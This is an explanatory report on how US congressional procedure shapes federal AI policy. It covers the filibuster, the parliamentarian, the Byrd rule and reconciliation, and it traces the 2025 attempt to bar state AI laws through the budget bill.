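# How the rules for budget bills, defense bills, spending bills and executive orders shape US AI policy

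## How Congress passes laws and why AI provisions travel on other bills

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has instead passed separate AI provisions, most of them inside larger bills on other subjects, especially the annual defense bill. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill the same way. Presidents have also issued executive orders on AI, which are written directions to federal agencies. These routes differ in how many votes they need, what a provision may say, whom it binds and how long it lasts. The differences will matter a good deal over the next two years because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029.

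### The ordinary path of a bill

Congress consists of the House of Representatives, whose 435 members serve two-year terms, and the Senate, whose 100 members, two from each state, serve six-year terms. A bill reaches the president only after both chambers pass identical text. A standalone bill deals with one subject and goes through Congress by itself. For example, a representative might write one that would require AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the steps that bill would have to go through.

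The Speaker of the House sends the bill to every committee with authority over some part of it. An incident-reporting bill might go to the committees on commerce and science, and each could work only on its own part. The Senate normally sends a bill to a single committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which ones get attention. A favored bill may get a hearing, where witnesses testify. Most bills never reach the next step, a markup, where members vote on changes to the text and then, by majority, on whether to report the bill to the full House.

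The majority party controls the House floor. For bills with wide support, its leaders use a procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine seats to the minority's four, sets the length of debate and decides which amendments, if any, members may offer. The House adopts those terms and then passes the bill, each by majority vote. A united majority can complete this process in days.

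Senate leaders have no comparable tool. To take up the incident-reporting bill, the majority leader can ask for unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting, or move to proceed to the bill. Senators can debate that motion, and then the bill itself, without limit.

If the Senate passes the bill, its version will probably differ from the House's. The chambers can send amended versions back and forth until one accepts the other's, or they can appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise, which each chamber must accept or reject without changes. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so Congress usually negotiates with the president beforehand.

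All of this has to happen within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any AI bill still pending will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

### The filibuster and cloture

Senate rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on most questions, so senators who oppose a bill can keep it from coming to a vote. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (Heitshusen and Beth, 2017) uses the term "filibuster" for any delaying tactic with that aim. The Constitution does not mention the filibuster, which *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) traces to an 1806 change in Senate rules that removed the majority's procedure for closing debate. Senators once had to hold the floor and keep talking to filibuster a bill, but today they only need to object.

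Supporters of a bill can limit debate through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate agree, usually 60 senators, the Senate can consider the bill for no more than 30 additional hours, and senators may offer only germane amendments (ones on the bill's own subject) that they submitted in advance. The final vote then takes a simple majority. So 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Opponents can also force supporters to go through cloture twice, once on the motion to proceed and once on the bill, which can take up a week or more of the Senate's time.

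More bills die in committee than at cloture. The 60-vote threshold probably contributes to some of those committee deaths, since a chair has little reason to work on a bill that cannot reach 60 votes, and a majority leader has little reason to give it a week of floor time. Bills that a majority would support usually fail because they cannot get 60 votes. AI bills have run into both problems. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it went no further. In September 2026, Thune was still working with Klobuchar on a successor and was unsure whether it would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

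Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January. Greene (2026) points out in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that this is enough to approve nominees and pass budget measures but not to end a filibuster. To end one, four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus.

The 56 members of the Democratic caucus could in principle abolish the filibuster by themselves. They would need 51 votes, because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts at least four members (Fetterman, Rosen, Warner and King) who publicly oppose doing so. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on December 1, had not committed either way by that date. Even without the filibuster, Trump could veto a bill, and Democrats are 11 votes short of the 67 needed to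 override him if every senator voted. Any federal AI law in 2027 or 2028 therefore needs either Trump's signature or a large bloc of Republican votes.

A narrower proposal could matter more for AI, because several pending AI safety bills have sponsors from both parties. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Republican, want to let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority while keeping the 60-vote threshold for other bills. Mesa reports that their plan needs 67 votes and that they want to hold the vote before Daines leaves in January.

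### The parliamentarian

When senators disagree about what the rules allow, they turn to the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan career official who advises whoever is presiding over the Senate. The Senate created the post in 1935. A senator who thinks a provision breaks a rule raises a point of order, a formal objection. The presiding officer rules on it, almost always as the parliamentarian advises, and any senator may appeal the ruling to the full Senate. The House has its own parliamentarian, whose duties include advising the Speaker on which committees should receive a bill.

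The parliamentarian has no vote, and on most questions a simple majority can reverse a ruling and set a new precedent. Senators call this the nuclear option when they use it to get around the cloture rule. In November 2013 Harry Reid, then the Democratic majority leader, raised a point of order that cloture on most nominations required only a simple majority. The presiding officer ruled against Reid, and 52 senators voted to reverse the ruling. Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Neither vote changed the text of the rule, which still requires three-fifths for cloture.

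The parliamentarian's advice matters most on budget bills. Reconciliation lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, and the Byrd rule lets any senator have non-budgetary provisions struck from such a bill. Overturning a ruling under the Byrd rule takes 60 votes, so a majority that could outvote the parliamentarian's advice on other bills generally has to accept it on these. Senate leaders can still dismiss the parliamentarian, as Republicans did with Robert Dove in 2001 after disputes over how they could use reconciliation.

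### Vehicles and must-pass bills

A sponsor who cannot get 60 votes or a week of floor time looks for another bill to attach the proposal to. A legislative vehicle is a bill that members expect to pass and use to carry provisions that might not pass alone. The best vehicles are must-pass bills, whose failure Congress considers too harmful to allow. The two kinds that come up every year are the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy, and the bills that fund the government.

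Until cloture, senators can usually offer amendments unrelated to a bill's subject, so they can propose an AI provision on almost any bill. The House requires amendments to be germane, but its majority can waive the requirement. When the chambers exchange versions of a bill, either may send back text on a different topic. The final compromise often comes to the floor as a single text that no one can amend, so a senator who dislikes one AI clause in a defense bill has to vote on the whole bill. The president can veto only the whole bill, not a single clause.

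But the managers of a must-pass bill also tend to remove anything that could cost it votes. The moratorium, the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws, failed in two bills within a year. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from the budget bill, and that House Republicans then tried and failed to add it to the defense bill.

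### Authorizing a program and paying for it

Congress governs most federal activity through two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program, tells an agency what it may or must do, and often names a sum that Congress may provide later. An appropriation gives the agency legal authority to spend, and the Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without one. The NDAA is an authorization. It can order the Pentagon to set up an AI testing program, but the money generally comes from a separate defense spending bill that a different committee writes.

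A program can therefore exist in law and have little or nothing to spend. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for fiscal year 2024 for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic AI research, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion. Some laws both create a program and fund it. The 2021 infrastructure law created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states grants for internet networks, and provided its $42.45 billion. Federal policymakers later used that money as leverage against state AI laws.

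Regular appropriations run for one fiscal year, beginning on October 1. When Congress has not passed them by then, as is usually the case, it passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds the government, mostly at existing levels. Members can steer an agency by adding an appropriations rider, a provision in a spending bill that sets policy, typically by forbidding the use of funds for a stated purpose.

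### Preemption and the state AI laws

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives federal law priority over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides it into two kinds. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. In implied preemption, courts infer that it does, either because federal rules leave no room for state ones or because the two conflict. The Supreme Court once gave a hypothetical example of such a conflict, in which no seller could obey both laws if federal law forbade selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbade selling those with less than 8 percent.

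Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A federal floor sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution limits than the federal standard but not looser ones. A federal ceiling bars stricter state laws. In 2016, weeks after Vermont began to require labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a much weaker federal requirement.

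Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, reviewed a century of federal preemption and found that Congress rarely displaces state law without supplying a federal rule. They add that the Supreme Court has required some federal scheme regulating private conduct before Congress may bar states from legislating. The original moratorium was weak on this point because it would have stopped enforcement of most state AI laws without replacing them.

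The dispute over AI is about who writes the rules while Congress does not. By one count that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite, 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024 alone, most of them narrow. In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Software companies have also pressed Congress to act through their trade group, BSA, whose *Preemption With Precision* (2026) argues that a company selling one model nationwide should not have to follow many conflicting sets of rules. The National Conference of State Legislatures opposes any override of state laws and says the states have done bipartisan work that Congress has not (quoted in S&P Global, 2025). Many members of Congress fall somewhere in between. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objects to preemption if the federal standard is too weak,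 which leaves room for a bargain over a strong one.

California's SB 53 is the state law that comes up most often in this dispute. It covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Their main duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, are to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and respect protections for whistleblowers. An Illinois law bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring. Texas's law is lighter. It prohibits the intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights and requires state agencies to disclose their use of AI. All three laws have been in force since January 1, 2026.

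New York's frontier AI law and a Colorado law on automated decisions will take effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado law replaces a stricter 2024 act that the state repealed weeks before it was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

### The routes compared

The table compares an ordinary bill with the other four routes. A sunset is the date a law sets for a provision to expire.

| Route | Votes needed | Limits on content | Whom it can bind | Usual duration |
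|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone bill | House majority; 60 senators for cloture, then a Senate majority; president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Only the Constitution | Companies, individuals and federal agencies; can preempt state law | Until repeal, unless it has a sunset |
| Reconciliation | Simple majority in both chambers; signature or override | Provisions must be budgetary; a senator can use the Byrd rule to strike the rest | Mostly taxpayers, agencies and recipients of federal money, including states | Varies; many provisions expire within the budget period, often ten years |
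| Defense bill (NDAA) | Same as a standalone bill, though members seldom let it fail | Few formal limits; in practice, whatever the negotiators will accept | Mainly the Defense Department and its contractors; in principle anyone | Policy lasts until repeal or sunset; most funding authorizations last one year |
| Spending bill | Same as a standalone bill, under threat of a government shutdown | Chamber rules discourage policy provisions; riders usually restrict the use of funds | Federal agencies and recipients of the money | One fiscal year, unless Congress renews the provision or makes it permanent |
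| Executive order | None; the president signs it alone | Needs a power that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president | Federal agencies; companies and states only indirectly, through contracts, grants or existing law | Until a president revokes it or a court blocks it |

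## The Byrd rule and what a budget bill may contain

Reconciliation lets a party with a bare Senate majority pass a law without any votes from the other party. Congress created the procedure in 1974 to bring tax and spending laws into line with its annual budget, and has used it to enact 25 laws since 1980, including the 2017 tax cuts and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. Under the Byrd rule, each provision of a reconciliation bill has to be about federal spending or revenue.

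### From budget resolution to final vote

The process starts with a budget resolution, a spending and revenue plan that both chambers adopt by majority vote and that never goes to the president. The resolution includes instructions, each of which gives a named committee a dollar target for changing spending, revenue or the federal debt limit. The committee chooses the policies to meet that target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) explains that if a committee gets no instruction, nothing in its jurisdiction can go into the bill. An AI provision can therefore be included only if the committee with jurisdiction over it gets an instruction. In the Senate that would usually be the Commerce Committee, which handles science and technology policy, or the Finance Committee for a tax.

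The committees send their text to their chamber's Budget Committee, which combines it into one bill without substantive changes. The House debates the bill for a few hours on terms that its Rules Committee sets. Opponents cannot filibuster the bill in the Senate. Senators vote without debate on whether to take it up, and the law then limits debate on the bill to 20 hours, split equally between the parties. Amendments must be germane.

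The 20-hour limit applies to debate but not to amendments. After it expires, senators can keep offering and voting on amendments until they have no more, usually with two minutes of explanation for each. Senators call this a vote-arama. The minority uses it to force votes on awkward subjects. A provision can survive every procedural objection and still be removed by a vote on an amendment, as the moratorium was. Final passage takes 51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's.

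The House then has to accept the Senate's text or negotiate over it, and the president can veto the result. Presidents have vetoed four reconciliation bills, all passed when the other party controlled both chambers of Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Trump could veto any budget bill they pass.

On average, Congress has taken 148 days to get from a budget resolution to a signed law. The Senate adopted the most recent successful resolution on April 23, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *S.Con.Res. 33*, 2026), and Trump signed the resulting law, the Secure America Act, 48 days later, on June 10. The law gave nearly $70 billion to immigration enforcement and border security.

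### The six tests

In the early 1980s, committees began loading reconciliation bills with provisions that had little to do with the budget. Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, told the Senate in October 1985 that its current reconciliation bill contained 122 extraneous items. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016), senators adopted Byrd's amendment against the practice by 96 votes to 0, and Congress made the rule permanent in 1990.

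The rule is now section 644 of title 2 of the United States Code. It has six tests, and failing any one of them makes a provision extraneous. A provision fails if:

- (A) it does not change outlays (the money the Treasury actually pays out) or revenues;
- (B) it raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has missed its target;
- (C) it falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee responsible for that part of the bill;
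- (D) its effects on spending or revenue are "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary components;
- (E) it would add to deficits in years after the period the bill covers, and nothing else in the same title offsets the cost;
- (F) it makes recommendations about Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability programs.

Tests B and E are mostly arithmetic. Test E is why so many tax cuts expire. In 2017 Republicans found enough offsetting revenue to make the corporate tax cut permanent but not enough for the cuts to individual rates, so they set those to expire.

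In 2026, Republicans lost a provision under test C that would have given the Secret Service $1 billion, including money for security work connected with Trump's planned White House ballroom. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that the parliamentarian ruled against it on May 16. The money had come through the Judiciary Committee's instruction, but the project involved several agencies that answer to other Senate committees, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

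Test A removes anything without a budget effect. According to fedbudgetguy's *The Senate's "Byrd Rule" Explained*, reporting requirements and policy changes that cost nothing fail it. A requirement that AI developers report safety incidents to the Commerce Department would therefore fail. Authorizations also fail, because changing an authorized amount does not change outlays until Congress passes an appropriation, according to Budget Counsel's annotated edition of the rule (2018). A bill's name is also extraneous, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act has no official short title because the Senate struck it.

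### "Terms and conditions"

Test A leaves one opening for policy, because the statute, in FindLaw's copy, also counts budget changes "brought about by changes in the terms and conditions under which outlays are made" and treats the terms on which "revenues are required to be collected" the same way. Congress can therefore use a budget bill to decide who qualifies for federal money and what recipients must do to get it. A tax credit's eligibility rules are the usual example.

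Commentators tend to shorten the statutory phrase to "necessary term or condition", as Weil (2025) does in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*. The word "necessary" does not appear in the statute. It comes from parliamentarians' advice over the years, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) summarizes. To qualify, a term has to be necessary or essential to working out how the government distributes or collects money. One way to check is to delete the condition and see whether the cost estimate changes. If it does not, the condition is arguably extraneous.

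The statute's wording is also narrower than some summaries suggest. The Congressional Research Service presents a change in terms and conditions as an alternative to a change in outlays or revenues. Budget Counsel attaches the phrase to the words "a change in outlays or revenues". On that reading, a new condition counts only if it affects how much money the government pays or collects. This matters for attempts to attach AI policy to a grant. If every state would accept the condition and take the same money as before, the condition has no effect on the budget.

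### How senators enforce the rule

Most of the work of applying the Byrd rule happens before the bill reaches the floor. Staff from both parties argue privately before the parliamentarian about individual provisions, a process called the Byrd bath. When the parliamentarian, currently Elizabeth MacDonough, advises that a provision is extraneous, its sponsors usually drop or rewrite it, so there are few formal precedents. Much of what outsiders know about the parliamentarian's reasoning comes from emails and memos that the Senate Budget Committee published in 2022.

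If the sponsors leave the provision in, a senator has to object on the floor to enforce the Byrd rule. The Secure America Act kept its short title and table of contents through the Senate process, presumably because nobody thought them worth an objection. A point of order can target as little as one word. If it succeeds, that text comes out, the rest of the bill continues, and nobody can offer the text again as an amendment.

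Supporters of a provision have two ways to save it, and both take 60 votes. They can move to waive the rule before the presiding officer decides, or appeal the decision afterward. A waiver lets through a provision that breaks the rule, while a successful appeal changes what the Senate treats as extraneous in future bills. Neither works often. Between 1985 and 2015, 60 of 70 points of order under the rule succeeded at least in part, and the Senate rejected 48 of 57 motions to waive.

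The Byrd rule does not apply in the House, but House members still have to take it into account. A House bill can lose its protection from the filibuster if it contains too much non-budgetary material, or anything outside the jurisdiction of every Senate committee with an instruction. In 2025 the House passed its bill, held it back while MacDonough reviewed the text, and then voted to remove the parts she had said could end that protection.

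### "Merely incidental" as a judgment of proportion

Most of the serious disputes are over test D, which requires the parliamentarian to weigh a provision's budget effect against its policy effect. The budget office estimates the budget effect in dollars, but nobody quantifies the policy effect. A provision can fail despite a large budget effect if its policy effect is larger still, or pass with a small budget effect if it does little else.

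The 2021 minimum wage ruling is the best-known example. Democrats wanted their pandemic relief bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. For a nearly identical bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years, directly affect the pay of 17 million workers, possibly affect the pay of another 10 million, and put 1.4 million people out of work. MacDonough advised that the budget effects were merely incidental. The $76.9 billion was more than the entire cost of the Secure America Act, so the size of the budget effect cannot have decided the question. According to Weil, MacDonough reasoned that the provision's main purpose was a broad change in labor policy.

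Later that year Democrats tried to give legal status to millions of undocumented immigrants through another budget bill. The budget office expected the plan to add well over $100 billion to deficits over ten years, largely because they would qualify for federal benefits. MacDonough again advised against it, calling it a "tremendous and enduring policy change", according to press reports quoted by Weil. The Democratic majority accepted her advice both times.

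An earlier pair of rulings shows how much drafting can matter. The 2010 health care law required most Americans to have insurance and charged a tax penalty to those who did not. In 2015 the House passed a budget bill that would have repealed both. Together with repeal of a similar requirement for employers, this would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian advised that the savings were "dwarfed" by the scope of a requirement that covered 270 million people. Senate Republicans then rewrote the provision to keep the requirement but cut the penalty to zero. Critics said the practical effect was the same, but the parliamentarian allowed it because the penalties were "inherently budgetary" and a budget bill could adjust them, even to zero.

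These rulings make it harder to regulate AI through a budget bill. The more a provision would change how companies build and sell AI, the more money it needs to involve, and no amount guarantees that the provision can stay in the bill.

### AI text in the budget bills of 2026

Congress has put AI text in a budget bill. Section 103 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure America Act* gives Customs and Border Protection $3.45 billion for border technology, which the agency may use to buy, among other things, inspection equipment with AI and machine learning. The agency may not spend that money on surveillance towers along the northern and southwestern borders unless it has tested and accepted them as "autonomous". The definition covers systems that use AI or other algorithms to detect and track items of interest in real time, and that can adjust their operation without continuous human control.

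This amounts to a small technical standard for AI that a company must meet to sell towers under this section. But the standard is a condition on one sum of money and binds the agency that spends it, so it doesn't apply to towers that a state or a rancher might buy. According to the Congressional Record, John Thune told the Senate that the bill would "do nothing more than fund" the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

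Republicans also planned another budget bill in 2026, which would have been their third in this Congress. The American Subcontractors Association's *House Advances FY 2027 Budget Resolution* (2026) reports that on July 22 the House adopted a resolution for the bill that instructed its committees on armed services, intelligence, agriculture and House administration. Those committees could have funded military AI. None of them handles the regulation of technology companies, so test C would have been an obstacle to rules for AI developers. Senate Republicans wanted a $350 billion bill, mostly for defense. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that by November 19 House Republicans were calling that plan dead on arrival without spending cuts. The Secure America Act is therefore the only budget bill Congress has enacted in 2026.

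### Five hypothetical AI provisions

No parliamentarian has ruled on any of the provisions below. The verdicts are this report's analysis, based on the six tests and the rulings above, and different drafting could change most of them.

**A tax on computing power.** A 5 percent tax on the computing that companies buy to train the largest AI models would very probably survive the Byrd rule. It would meet test A because it raises revenue, and test E would be no obstacle because the tax would reduce deficits. The Finance Committee would need an instruction, and the bill would have to start in the House, as the Constitution requires for taxes. The bill could define a taxable model and require companies to report their computing use to the tax authorities, because both are terms on which the government collects the money. A duty to send the same figures to safety regulators is not such a term,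 so a senator could have it removed. If Congress set the tax so high that companies stopped training large models, it would raise almost nothing, and opponents could argue that its real purpose was a ban.

**Funding for a federal testing institute.** Suppose the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The funding would probably comply with the Byrd rule if the bill appropriated the money, but merely authorizing the institute would fail test A. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, notes that Congress has used reconciliation since 2021 to fund programs that the annual spending bills normally cover. The Commerce Committee would need an instruction, and the funding would have to end within the budget period or be offset by savings. Congress could tell the institute which risks to test for, since that describes what the money buys.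 It could probably not require every developer to hand over its models, because most developers would receive none of the money. A requirement limited to developers that take federal grants would have a better chance.

**A licensing requirement with a fee.** A third bill might require companies to get a federal license, for a $1 million fee, before training models above a certain size. The license requirement would probably fail the Byrd rule. The fee brings in revenue, so the provision meets test A, but perhaps a few dozen companies would pay it, and the budget effect would be tiny next to the power to decide who may build advanced AI. The health insurance rulings are a close parallel, because the parliamentarian objected to changing the requirement but accepted changes to the payment. A fee without the license might pass, but it would then be a small tax.

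By the same logic, if Congress passed a licensing law in the ordinary way, with 60 votes for cloture, a later majority could probably use a budget bill to cut the law's fines to zero. The licensing requirement would remain, but companies would have much less reason to comply.

**Liability for developers.** A provision letting people sue AI developers for harm that their models cause would almost certainly fail the Byrd rule, because damages pass between private parties and barely change federal outlays or revenues. Supporters could point to taxes on the damages or the cost of federal court time, but these effects are clearly incidental. Attaching the right to sue to a federal grant might not save the provision. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argue that lawsuits by people outside a grant agreement cannot be a term of the grant, because they arise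 long after the money is paid and have effects unrelated to it. A provision shielding developers from lawsuits would face the same problem.

**An outright bar on state AI laws** would also fail, and it is the clearest case of the five, because it neither spends nor raises federal money. Weil considers the best counterargument, that state rules might raise the price of the AI products federal agencies buy, and finds the link far too remote. The minimum wage increase had a much more direct effect on the budget and still failed. A drafter's remaining option is to make the bar a condition on federal money, so that a state that keeps its AI laws loses a grant. The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium eventually tried this.

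### Ignoring or replacing the parliamentarian

These verdicts depend on the Senate majority following the parliamentarian's advice, which it does not have to do. The vice president, or whichever senator is presiding, could rule that an AI provision complies with the Byrd rule even if the parliamentarian has said it does not. The 60-vote requirement would then fall on the provision's opponents, who would need that many votes to overturn the ruling. Weil adds that the majority could defeat their appeal by tabling it, which takes a simple majority. The majority could also replace the parliamentarian with someone more accommodating, as Republicans did in 2001.

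Senators from both parties have overridden the parliamentarian's advice on other matters, including nominations in 2013 and 2017. The most relevant other case is from May 2025, when Republicans wanted to cancel California's electric vehicle rules with a simple-majority procedure meant for overturning federal regulations. MacDonough advised that the procedure did not apply. NOTUS's *Republicans Are About to Overrule the Parliamentarian* reported that Republican leaders were telling senators to disregard her advice. The Senate then canceled the rules. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, warned that the party would do the same "on anything else", including reconciliation.

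Weeks later Republicans got around the parliamentarian on a budget bill without defying a ruling. The presiding officer takes budget figures from the chair of the Senate Budget Committee, who belongs to the majority. In 2025 the chair counted the extension of the 2017 tax cuts as costing nothing, on the ground that it continued existing policy. This got the extension past test E. In a memo, Senator Padilla's office complained that Republicans were refusing to meet with the parliamentarian about the plan. Democrats had a point, since the maneuver avoided a 60-vote threshold. But it would help little with AI regulation, because it works on the tests that depend on arithmetic. A licensing duty or a bar on state laws would fail because of its policy effects, which the chair has no authority to estimate.

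Republican leaders said repeatedly in 2025 that they would not openly overrule MacDonough on reconciliation. Early in the year, Thune called doing so "totally akin to killing the filibuster". Asked again on June 2, he said, "We're not going there" (Carney, 2025, *Thune vows not to overrule parliamentarian on megabill*). Later that month, MacDonough rejected Medicaid changes that Republicans were counting on for hundreds of billions of dollars in savings. Some Republicans wanted her fired, but Thune answered that overruling her "would not be a good outcome for getting a bill done" (Washington Examiner, 2025, *Thune rejects GOP calls to sideline Senate parliamentarian*).

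Thune may not have had the votes to do otherwise. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes, and a column in TheBlaze, a conservative outlet unhappy with the result, named six Republican senators who would not support overriding the filibuster. Democrats faced a similar decision in 2021, when Representative Ro Khanna urged Vice President Harris to overrule MacDonough on the minimum wage, but Harris did not.

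The pressure returned in June 2026, when Trump called for MacDonough to be fired over the SAVE America Act, a Republican elections bill. *Thune pushes back on Trump's call to fire Senate parliamentarian* (Penley, 2026) reports that Thune resisted, saying Republicans lacked the votes to pass the bill anyway. MacDonough kept the job. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) connects the renewed attacks to the growing use of reconciliation for annual funding, which gives the parliamentarian more of Congress's work to review.

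A determined majority could therefore put AI regulation into a budget bill, but it would have to give up most of the filibuster's protection, since the next majority could use the same precedent for whatever it wanted. Republicans declined to make that trade for tax and Medicaid provisions at the center of their program. Neither party seems likely to make it for an AI provision that divides its own members.

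## The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws through the budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans wrote a ten-year bar on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, spent June rewriting the provision to satisfy the Byrd rule. The Senate removed it from the bill on July 1. The provision had five main versions.

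| Version | Length | States it would bind | What a state could lose | Parliamentarian's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, passed May 22 | Ten years | All | No money; its AI laws would simply be unenforceable | Probably none before Cruz replaced it |
| Cruz's first rewrite, June 5 | Ten years | All, on a literal reading | All its BEAD money | No known clearance |
| "Temporary pause", public on June 25 | Ten years | Those that got BEAD money after the bill became law | In dispute: a share of $500 million or of $42.45 billion | Cleared it on June 21, then reopened the review |
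| Revised pause, June 27 | Ten years | Those that took some of the new $500 million | The new money, and perhaps its whole BEAD grant if it took the new money and broke the terms | Allowed it if the conditions applied only to the new money |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29 | Five years | Same as the revised pause | Same as the revised pause | No separate ruling known |

### A ban beside an unrelated appropriation

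Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million, available until September 2034, to replace its old business systems with commercial AI and improve its cybersecurity. Subsection (c) barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, under *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025).

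The term "automated decision system" covered a lot of software that few people would call AI, including any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, an analysis of a later draft, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the definition could stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and the models used to set utility rates.

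The exceptions were narrow. States could still enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty, and they could keep laws that cleared the way for AI. Supporters said the bill also spared generally applicable laws, such as a consumer protection statute that treats an AI product like any other product. Weil found no support for this in the text. To qualify for that second exception, a law had to impose no special requirements on AI, charge only reasonable fees, and have the primary purpose of removing legal obstacles to AI or speeding its adoption. Consumer protection laws have other purposes, so a state could have lost the power to apply them to AI.

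Supporters argued that AI products cross state lines and that only Congress should regulate them. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made this case to the Associated Press: "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states" (Fortune, 2025). But he was unsure that the ban could get through Senate procedure.

That doubt was reasonable. The $500 million presumably served to pair the ban with a budget item, but neither part depended on the other. The Commerce Department could buy its software regardless of how California regulated chatbots, and deleting subsection (c) would have left the cost at $500 million. Weil wrote that it "strains credulity" to call the ban a necessary condition of that spending. The sponsors also could not count on the ban going unnoticed, since Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate on June 3 that he would challenge it under the Byrd rule.

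The House had passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, as Sullivan (2025) noted in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would have voted against it. If she had voted no and no other votes had changed, the bill would have failed.

Accounts differ on whether the parliamentarian ever ruled on the House text. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that she rejected it. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, says that Cruz rewrote it in anticipation of a violation. The second account fits the timing better. On the day Cruz published his replacement, Majority Leader John Thune still answered "we'll see" when reporters asked whether the provision would survive the Byrd rule, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation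 moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025).

### Cruz's first rewrite

The replacement, released on June 5, dropped the money for Commerce Department software and moved the ban into the law that created BEAD, the broadband grant program. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces the draft, which added $500 million to the program and let grant recipients build AI infrastructure as well as internet networks.

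The draft also added subsections (p) and (q). Subsection (p) barred the Commerce Department from committing BEAD money to any state that was not complying with (q), which repeated the House ban almost word for word but left out the exception for criminal laws.

Cruz had added a grant condition next to the old ban without making the ban depend on the grant. Subsection (q), which contained the ban, did not mention funding, so a state that sought no federal money would still have been unable to enforce its AI laws. News reports nonetheless described the ban as a condition on funding. Nicole Alvarez, an analyst at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it a direct federal prohibition and argued that it should fail the Byrd rule.

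The draft also affected money already committed to states. By June 2025 the department had "obligated" the BEAD money, meaning it had made a binding commitment to pay the states, but it had paid out little of it. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the department could "deobligate" those grants, or withdraw the commitment to pay, for states that regulated AI companies.

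### The temporary pause and the first clearance

Cruz's staff rewrote the section again while Republicans and Democrats argued over the bill before the parliamentarian. On June 21, Senate Budget Committee Democrats announced that the provision had survived, according to MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). Covington's lawyers called its survival a surprise.

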